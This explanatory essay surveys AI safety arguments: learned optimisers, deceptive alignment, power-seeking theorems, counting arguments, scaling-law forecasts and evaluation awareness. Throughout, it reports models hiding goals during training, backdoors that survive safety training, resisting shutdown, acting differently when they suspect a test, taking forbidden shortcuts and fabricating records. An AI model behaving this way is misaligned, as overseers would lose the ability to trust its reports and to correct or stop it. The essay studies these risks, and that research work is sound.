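Bengio and colleagues want a predictor without goals because they think ordinary training can give a system goals of its own. Researchers disagree about what today's reliance on machine learning means for AI safety. Some say warnings about systems with their own goals apply to today's AI because training rewards behaviour, and many different aims could produce the same behaviour. Others say machine learning makes AI easier to direct than a person or a hand-built agent, because developers can adjust every parameter.

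### Two objectives in one system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap has a purpose, because someone designed it to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal, because it does not search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that score well. Most image classifiers are not, but training could produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best, and that network would be an optimiser too.

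Such a network involves two objectives. The base objective is the training objective, which developers choose. The learned objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the "mesa-objective" after the Greek for "below", is the one the network uses to choose its outputs. Nobody writes it. In simplified form:

training picks the parameters whose behaviour scores highest on the base objective

the network picks the behaviour that scores highest on the learned objective

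Training may give a system an objective that differs from the one it was trained on, and once training ends, only the system's own objective still guides it. If the two objectives agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, the system can stay competent and pursue the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has learned to value sweeping dusty floors. In training, this keeps the floors clean. If the robot later finds that it can scatter the dust again, it will, because then it has more to sweep. They also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who care about food and company and sometimes decide not to have children. They consider this analogy evocative but say it would not survive close scrutiny.

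It is less obvious why training would produce an optimiser at all. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. Suppose developers can afford P units of training, and the system will meet N kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Training can tune a ready-made response for each kind, or it can use f(x) units to build a search procedure that adds x units of its own in every situation. Each situation then gets:

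(P − f(x)) / N + x

If every unit of search uses up ten units of training, search is worthwhile only when a system faces more than ten kinds of situation. Real tasks do not divide up this neatly, but the model gives a reason to expect search in systems that face varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that building many narrow services, as Drexler proposed, might make learned optimisers less likely. Developers have since built broad models instead. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were certain that no existing system was a dangerous optimiser of this kind, and their argument was about later systems.

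### Which unwanted goals would score well

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) applies the argument to models trained as chatbots are, by pre-training and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under its looser definition, a system has a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome.

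They expect training to favour goals that correlate with reward across many tasks, including some unwanted ones. People rate answers by what they believe, so a convincing answer can earn more reward than a truthful one. Raising the number the supervisor records earns reward on any task. Many tasks also require money or tools, so a system might come to value acquiring resources for its own sake.

One objection is that a capable model would understand what its developers meant. Ngo and colleagues answer that a model can understand an intention without having it as a goal, because training selects the model's goals by score, rather than the model choosing them. They accept that a system might learn good goals alongside bad ones, but doubt that the good ones would reliably constrain its behavior. If a system values both honesty and making money, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours,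 a wide enough search for profitable strategies will find some that are honest only by its own standard.

Ngo and colleagues offer modest evidence that networks have goals. Researchers have found networks that learned to plan in games and navigation tasks without being designed to, but Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such networks plan towards goals. They also cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that was trained to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned a general notion of following instructions. This is a good example of a goal that extends beyond the training data, but it was the goal the developers wanted.

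The hardest case for developers is a system that has an unwanted goal and can work out that it is in training. If its goal concerns only immediate results, it acts on that goal, scores badly, and is changed by training. A system with a goal for the distant future does better by behaving well for now, because a high score protects its goal from change and makes people more likely to deploy it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. According to Ngo and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and others tested part of the idea in 2024 by training models to behave well in training and badly when the date indicated deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This shows that training can fail to remove a hidden pattern of behaviour, though here researchers had put it there on purpose.

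### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A system with the wrong goal might still be harmless, as a robot that likes sweeping mostly would be. The argument that such a system would be harmful relies on instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

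Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

V is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. R is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent, which stays in one state forever, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of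 two such numbers.

Their theorems compare all the ways of distributing the same rewards over the states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is "off", and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. "Off" gets the 3 in only two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run reward avoids being switched off. With 999 other end states instead of two, "off" gets the highest reward in one assignment in a thousand. The same holds in the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single end state and staying alive keeps thousands within reach. Under most reward functions the best policy is not to die immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's score.

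This result concerns optimal policies in finite worlds, not which reward functions developers will use or which goals training will produce. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good rewards and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They add that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power, in their sense, would disempower others.

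In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gap is too wide. Money would help with many of a person's goals, he writes, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

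Thorstad also objects to the theorems by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there, so the same reasoning implies that developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably say that a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they will resist being switched off.

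*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It proves that an agent's options cannot all be ranked by power or any other convergent aim, but argues that results about convergent aims should predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of near-absolute power. If so, the limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would reduce a system's reasons to seek power as well as its chances of getting it.

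### The case that training makes AI easy to direct

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents cannot see or edit a child's brain, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still turn out reasonably kind. Pope and Belrose argue that developers are in a far better position than parents. Steven Byrnes quotes their piece at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

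Developers can read every parameter and calculate which change to each would make the wanted behaviour more likely. The spam filter showed this on a small scale when one legitimate message moved the weight of "meeting" from 0.50 to −2.41. Developers also control everything the system observes, and they can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Pope and Belrose argue that training would remove even a secret plan to kill people, because it would dismantle the circuits that held the plan and rebuild them into something that improves performance. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In a passage quoted in the comments on Byrnes's essay, they add that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next.

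Byrnes replies that a person can hold a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He finds much of the optimism plausible for systems trained like present language models, but expects powerful AI to work more like a brain and keep learning as it thinks. The results of testing such a system would be in doubt as soon as the system learned something new. Belrose answers in the comments that developers can include this learning in their tests, and that the argument depends only on having some way to optimise the system's parameters directly.

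That is a fair answer about testing, but it doesn't address the secret plan. The correction rule changes whatever contributed to a bad score, and a plan that the system never acts on in training doesn't contribute to a bad score. Pope and Belrose's argument therefore depends on the plan taking up capacity that training could put to better use. The plan might do so, but the behaviour that Hubinger and others planted in 2024 often survived further training.

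### Counting the rules that fit

People who expect training to give systems unwanted goals often use a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Here, the argument is that many different goals would score well in training and only one of them is intended, so training will probably produce one of the others.

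In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. The agent earns exactly the same reward whether its goal is "go to doors" or "go to red things". The two goals lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door or a red box.

If we describe objects by shape and colour, there are four kinds. Training settles what the agent should do about two of them: seek red doors, and ignore things that are neither red nor doors. The agent could seek or ignore each of the other two, blue doors and red boxes, so four rules fit the data. One of these is the intended rule, which has a 25% chance if we count them equally. But if the doors in training were also all large and everything else was small, describing size as well gives eight kinds of object, and training still settles only two.

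| Features described | Kinds of object | Kinds left open | Rules that fit | Intended rule's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, colour | 4 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| Shape, colour, size | 8 | 6 | 64 | 1.6% |
| Shape, colour, size, material | 16 | 14 | 16,384 | 0.006% |

The agent, the mazes and the training are the same in every row and only the description changes, so these shares cannot be the probability that the agent learns to seek doors. That probability depends on which rules training favours. If this kind of network picks up shape before colour nine times in ten, and hardly ever learns the more complicated rules, the intended rule has a chance of about 90%. If it picks up colour first nine times in ten, the chance is about 10%. Anyone can find out which is true by training some agents and showing them a blue door, but not by counting. Developers can also change the odds. In the CoinRun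 video game, varying the coin's position in a few per cent of training episodes was enough to correct an agent's aim.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make the same objection with real networks. They argue that if counting worked, it would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. The number of ways to answer every possible problem while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways fail on new problems. Yet such networks do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues did find networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere, by rewarding failure on held-out examples. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training reached, but they scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while the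 ordinary network scored 98.5%.

So training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others, and they are often the ones developers want. But most of this evidence comes from tests that resemble the training data. The new sums are similar to the old ones, and an agent that seeks red things would also pass any test in mazes with red doors. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different. This extends the evidence somewhat, but a system that could tell training from deployment would be a much harder case.

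In the discussion under the essay, defenders of counting say they never meant to weight every goal equally. They would weight goals by simplicity, and they think the other goals would still outweigh the intended one. Another reply is that scheming, meaning hiding one's goals to gain power, is unlike bad addition. A system able to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so the training data could not rule out any goal. This is the best defence of the counting argument, but it assumes that training has already produced a system with long-term goals and the skill to hide them. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. They put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1%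 or less. Justifying such a low figure would require measurements of what training favours in large models, and a general tendency towards smooth functions is weak evidence for it.

Turner and colleagues' theorems also rely on counting possible values, and Thorstad objects to them for the same reason. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of reshuffling that person's values over these outcomes favour a crime, but those other values were never likely, so the person's decency is not luck. How likely such values are in an AI depends on its training, which the theorems leave out.

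### Goals or characters

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a true goal underneath its behaviour. They see a goal as a way of describing a pattern of behaviour. For example, a frog snaps at flies, and where it lives, small black dots are usually flies. They think there is no fact about whether the frog is really after flies or dots. This view is reasonable for frogs, but it does not remove the problem with the red doors. Once a blue door appears, the two descriptions of the system's goal predict different behaviour, and the warning depends only on that difference. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

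It is harder to tell whether a language model has goals of its own, because it learns from text by people with all kinds of aims. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence from Jacob Andreas in 2022 that these models represent the goals of the people whose writing they continue, and use those goals to imitate them. A goal might then belong to the character the model is playing, and a different prompt could bring out a different character. Byrnes argues that a language model has no clear built-in difference between expecting a word and wanting it.

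Russell imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad tested this scenario on GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and whether it would do the same. It refused, explaining that the point was to save lives. The model therefore supplied a limit that the instruction had left out, which a program with a hard-coded objective could not do. Its answer is weaker evidence about goals, because a model playing a decent assistant would give that answer whether or not it respected the same limit during a long task with tools.

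People who expect the opposite also need evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for arguing that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences without offering a theory that data could refute. The idea of characters at least suggests a test, since a stable goal should persist when the prompt assigns a different role and a character's goal should not. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful much more broadly, could mean that training has changed the character.

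A character can still be an agent if a loop like the one in Codex carries out its commands. A character that pursues a goal over hundreds of steps has the same instrumental reasons as any other agent to keep its access and avoid shutdown, for as long as the character lasts. But developers can remove a character's goal by changing the prompt, whereas a goal stored in the parameters would return in every new conversation until they retrained the model.

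## How far the behaviour of a trained system can be predicted

If developers could forecast what a system will do, it would matter less whether training had given it goals. People who call today's AI "only machine learning" often add that it is predictable. Whether they are right depends on what developers want to forecast. At least in the short run, developers can forecast average performance well, such as the share of 1,000 exam questions a model will answer correctly. They are moderately good at forecasting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. They are poor at forecasting conduct in new situations, such as what a coding agent will do the first time it comes across a colleague's password.

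### Repeatable programs that nobody can foresee

A deterministic program can still be very hard to predict. One argument for the predictability of a trained model is that it is a fixed set of numbers on which a computer does arithmetic. Chatbots usually choose each token by a weighted random draw, but developers can switch that off, and then the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. This repeatability helps anyone who investigates an accident afterwards, but a forecast has to be made before the model runs.

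A system can follow a simple rule and still be hard to predict without running it. A well-known arithmetic puzzle uses such a rule: halve a whole number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18. From 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs above 9,000 on the way. Nobody could tell this by looking at 27, and the practical way to find out is to carry out the steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

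Some programs are still easy to predict in some respects. For example, programmers can prove that a chess engine will only make legal moves. Without such a proof, a forecaster needs a quantity that follows a regular pattern even though the details of the behaviour do not. For language models, the best such quantity so far is the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token.

### The scaling law

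Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because earlier text never fully determines the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The other letters are constants the researchers estimate from the results.

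DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants, the formula gives:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.2849 ≈ 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92

A loss of 1.92 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly seven (e^1.92) equally likely tokens. The formula gives 1.97 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Both models used the same amount of computing power, so the formula predicts that Chinchilla, the smaller model trained on more data, makes better use of it. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks, although it was about four times the size of the largest models used to fit the formula. Developers can only afford to train their largest models once, so a forecast like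 this is very useful to them.

The constants were less certain than they looked. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the same formula to them. In the table, the first loss is for Chinchilla and the second is for a hypothetical model with ten times its parameters and data.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Loss, Chinchilla | Loss, ten times larger |
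|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the difference arose mainly because they had averaged the errors of their fit instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. The same mistake made their published confidence intervals too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

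The two fits differ by less than 3% for Chinchilla. For the larger model, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.806, which is impossible under the refit because it implies that no model can get below 1.817. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in new experiments, where the formula's forecasts got worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the forecast runs grew. The scaling law is therefore a good guide to runs that use somewhat more computing power than the fitted ones, but it becomes doubtful for runs that use far more.

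Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.05 lower than Gopher's. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points higher than Gopher, and the formula could not have predicted that gain.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, arithmetic with three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, developers would get no warning from smaller models.

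Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers keep score. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics. One of these, exact match, gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right:

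| Chance for each token | Chance for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can climb steadily while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, a success rate of 0.1% will usually be measured as zero, so the model seems to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, or used enough questions to detect rare successes, most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

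This convincingly explains why many of the jumps appeared, and it means forecasters who track the right quantity may see one coming. The jumps can still be harmful, because for many purposes exact match is the score that matters. For example, a bank transfer with nine out of ten account digits correct still goes to the wrong account.

A more worrying example is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to produce that doubling. Real steps are not equally hard, and ten attempts is a small sample. Even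 so, a forecaster would have needed to know the success rate per step and the number of steps in a successful attack before any model had completed the attack.

### Forecasting scores on tasks

Recent work tries to predict task scores directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025), one of the more optimistic papers, reports that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length as a second input, and its formula accurately predicted the scores of two Llama-2 models.

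*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) casts more doubt on simple formulas, because accuracy improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. It trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts missed the true accuracy by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The method is accurate enough for most planning, but it needs a record of the model's scores on the task, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has tested. Its forecasts also come from a second network, which people can't read the way they can read a formula.

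*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scaling laws for task performance have proved much noisier than those for loss. It therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models with a given amount of pre-training can reach after further training, rather than the score of a particular model. This estimate may be more useful for safety, since people who worry about an ability want to know how strong it could get.

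### How well people have forecast progress

Forecasts of the whole field also have to allow for new methods and bigger budgets, which no scaling law covers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The forecasters did worst on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

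Official forecasts of hacking ability have also been too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, and The Decoder reports that nobody could yet say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

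In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam sees the opposite error in forecasts of real work based on benchmarks. He compares these forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real tasks are messier than tests that a program can mark. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is compatible with Epoch AI's results on benchmark scores, because a model can improve very fast on tests while improving more slowly at work that tests leave out.

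When the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey and at AISI were wrong about benchmarks and hacking, they mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Their errors weaken the common reassurance that AI is predictable and that dangerous abilities are therefore many years away, though they don't change what a particular trained model will do tomorrow.

### Predicting a single answer

Like the spam filter's error rate, a language model's average score does not show which of its answers will be wrong.

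*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tests how well a language model's success on a question can be predicted. It rates every question on 19 kinds of demand that the question makes on whoever answers it. A random forest, a standard statistical model that combines many decision trees, then learns from the language model's past results how likely the language model is to succeed on a question with those ratings. The paper compares this with two predictors that work from the text of the question, one of them a fine-tuned Llama model. The Llama predictor took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, and the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. People can also see from the ratings why the forecast for a question is low.

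This kind of predictor works well on questions like the ones it learned from. A good one is also calibrated, meaning that among questions where it forecasts a 90% chance of a correct answer, the model gets about 90% right. A company could use these forecasts to send doubtful questions to a person.

A simpler method would be to ask the model how sure it is. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares 12 models' self-assessments on several dimensions with the correctness of each answer, controlling for the length of the text and outside ratings of difficulty. Controlling for difficulty matters because hard questions tend to get both wrong answers and low self-assessments. If self-assessments only tracked difficulty, a developer could get the same information from an outside rating.

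Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of success doesn't predict what a model will do when it fails, which matters for safety. Two medical chatbots may each have a 95% chance of getting a dose right. If one asks for more information in the remaining 5% of cases and the other recommends ten times the correct dose, the second is more dangerous even though both have the same forecast. This matters less for a spam filter, which can get a given message wrong in only one way because it has only two possible outputs.

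Errors also accumulate when a system works in steps. Suppose a coding agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, needs 100 steps, and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so this figure is too pessimistic as a forecast. Predicting how a long task will end therefore requires knowing which mistakes the agent catches, as well as how reliable its single outputs are.

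### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Before release, developers often want to know about something that has never happened in their tests, such as an agent deleting a customer's data. A simple calculation gives the most that a clean record can prove. If the true chance of failure in each use is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is:

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. So after n clean tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

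After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a thousand, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but a system that fails once in every thousand uses would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the tests can't rule out that rate. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

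Testing on a random sample often predicts the behaviour of a narrow system well enough. The developer of a spam filter can test it on 3,000 new messages drawn at random from the mail it will sort. Each test takes a fraction of a second, anyone can tell whether the filter was right, and the worst result is a lost message. Three million tests would be feasible if somebody had the labels. Spammers change their methods, but a developer can keep testing on new mail and will notice when the error rate rises.

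Every part of this is harder with a general agent. Three million tasks of an hour each would take more than 340 years of running time. A company can run many copies at once, but someone or something has to check every result. The tests may not be independent either. If a team writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 variations of each, and an agent treats all the variations alike, the 3,000 tests carry about as much information as 30. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10%, or up to 100,000 failures in a million uses.

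The harder condition to meet is that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose they cover 99% of what people will ask an agent to do, and the agent fails half the time on the remaining 1%. It would then fail 5,000 times in a million uses, five times what the bound seemed to allow, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal those failures. The developer of a spam filter can at least say where its inputs come from, but users of a general agent invent new tasks, and companies connect it to software its developers have never seen.

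A trained system's behaviour in new situations is partly predictable. Miller found, in work that Belrose and Pope cite, that good results in training usually carry over to rather different test data, which is a reason to expect competence to generalise. The finding is a weaker reason for confidence about the rare cases where an agent has something to gain from breaking a rule, since a system can have a high average score and still behave badly in all of them.

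Developers know that fixed tests are limited. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining them with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in these audits other AI agents use large amounts of computing power to look for failures, and that they have found models fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search can find rare failures that thousands of random tests would miss, but it can't measure how often they will happen, because the auditors deliberately look where failures are most likely.

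### When a model suspects a test

Advanced language models, unlike spam filters, can often recognise a test, and this may change how they behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, and a small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that they do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving the model a task with a tempting shortcut that it was not supposed to take. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Someone who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often the model took the shortcut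 without that sentence. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative, since the work took a couple of days and covered one environment, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a larger comparison. Infobae reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

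The likely reason is that the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. Some took it for a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The right response to an injection is to ignore the hidden text, so these models ignored the warning. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist an injection. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

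The two results together make prediction harder than either would alone. The error can go in either direction and depends on what the model infers the examiner wants, so there is no simple correction. If models always behaved better in tests, developers could treat a test score as an upper limit and allow a margin. A realistic test may also not stay realistic. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that newer models recognise test environments that earlier models had treated as real, sometimes from small inconsistencies in a tool's simulated results.

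If a model can distinguish tests from use, the 3/n bound does not apply to its failure rate in use, even if the test tasks are exactly the ones users will bring. Three thousand tests without a failure then bound its failure rate only on inputs it classifies as tests.

From what developers publish, it is hard to judge how much this matters for the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal activity found that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema found almost no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. If a model noticed the test in every run but still did exactly what it would have done otherwise,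 the tests would remain informative.

### What would settle the question

Developers could measure how much the signs of a test change a system's behaviour by running the same tasks twice, once with those signs and once with as few as possible, and publishing the difference. They could also do more comparisons like Hsu and Arnesen's. If the gap between behaviour in tests and in use stayed within a few percentage points for several generations of models, test results would deserve much more trust than they do now.

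To find out whether anyone can predict a system's behaviour in new situations, developers would have to make forecasts that could prove wrong. Before releasing an agent, a company could predict how often it will show certain behaviours, such as exceeding its permissions or hiding a mistake, in types of work that the company's tests did not cover. After six months, outsiders could check the forecasts against records of actual use, much as Epoch AI checked the forecasts for 2025. They could also check predictions of how far a trait will spread after further training on a narrow task. If machine learning is predictable in this sense, such forecasts should be accurate, and clearly more accurate than a guess that the agent will behave as it did in the tests.

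This would work for failures that happen often enough to count, but not for a catastrophe that could happen once. The same bound applies to use as to testing, so a million uses without a disaster are compatible with a rate of three in a million. A forecast for those cases would need evidence other than the absence of past disasters, such as a proof that the system cannot take the action, or enough knowledge of the rule it has learned to work out what that rule implies in untested cases.

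## When correct training data teach the wrong rule

A system may learn a rule that nobody intended even if every label in its training data is correct, and test scores do not show which rule it has learned. Researchers found this problem in narrow systems such as image classifiers years before they had general agents to study.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether a neural network trained to detect pneumonia would still work at other hospitals. The network did well on scans from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise where a scan came from, for instance from a metal token that appeared only on one hospital's scans. Since pneumonia was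 more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use this result as an example of the wider problem of shortcut learning.

Suppose, to exaggerate, that 90% of the scans from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 10% of those from hospital B do. A rule that labels a scan "pneumonia" if it contains A's token, and "healthy" otherwise, is right 90% of the time without using any information about the lungs. It also gets about 90% on a new test set from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, whose scans don't have that token, it labels every patient healthy.

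Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut if it passes tests resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and could only guess once the researchers moved the objects. Shape and position predicted the training labels equally well, although people would have assumed that they were meant to use shape. Collecting many more pictures of the same kind would not have helped, and they note that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

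### Fifty networks with the same score

The metal token helped to predict pneumonia in the training data, so a second network trained on the same scans would probably have used it too. In other cases, several rules fit the training data equally well, and chance determines which one a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out in-domain data.

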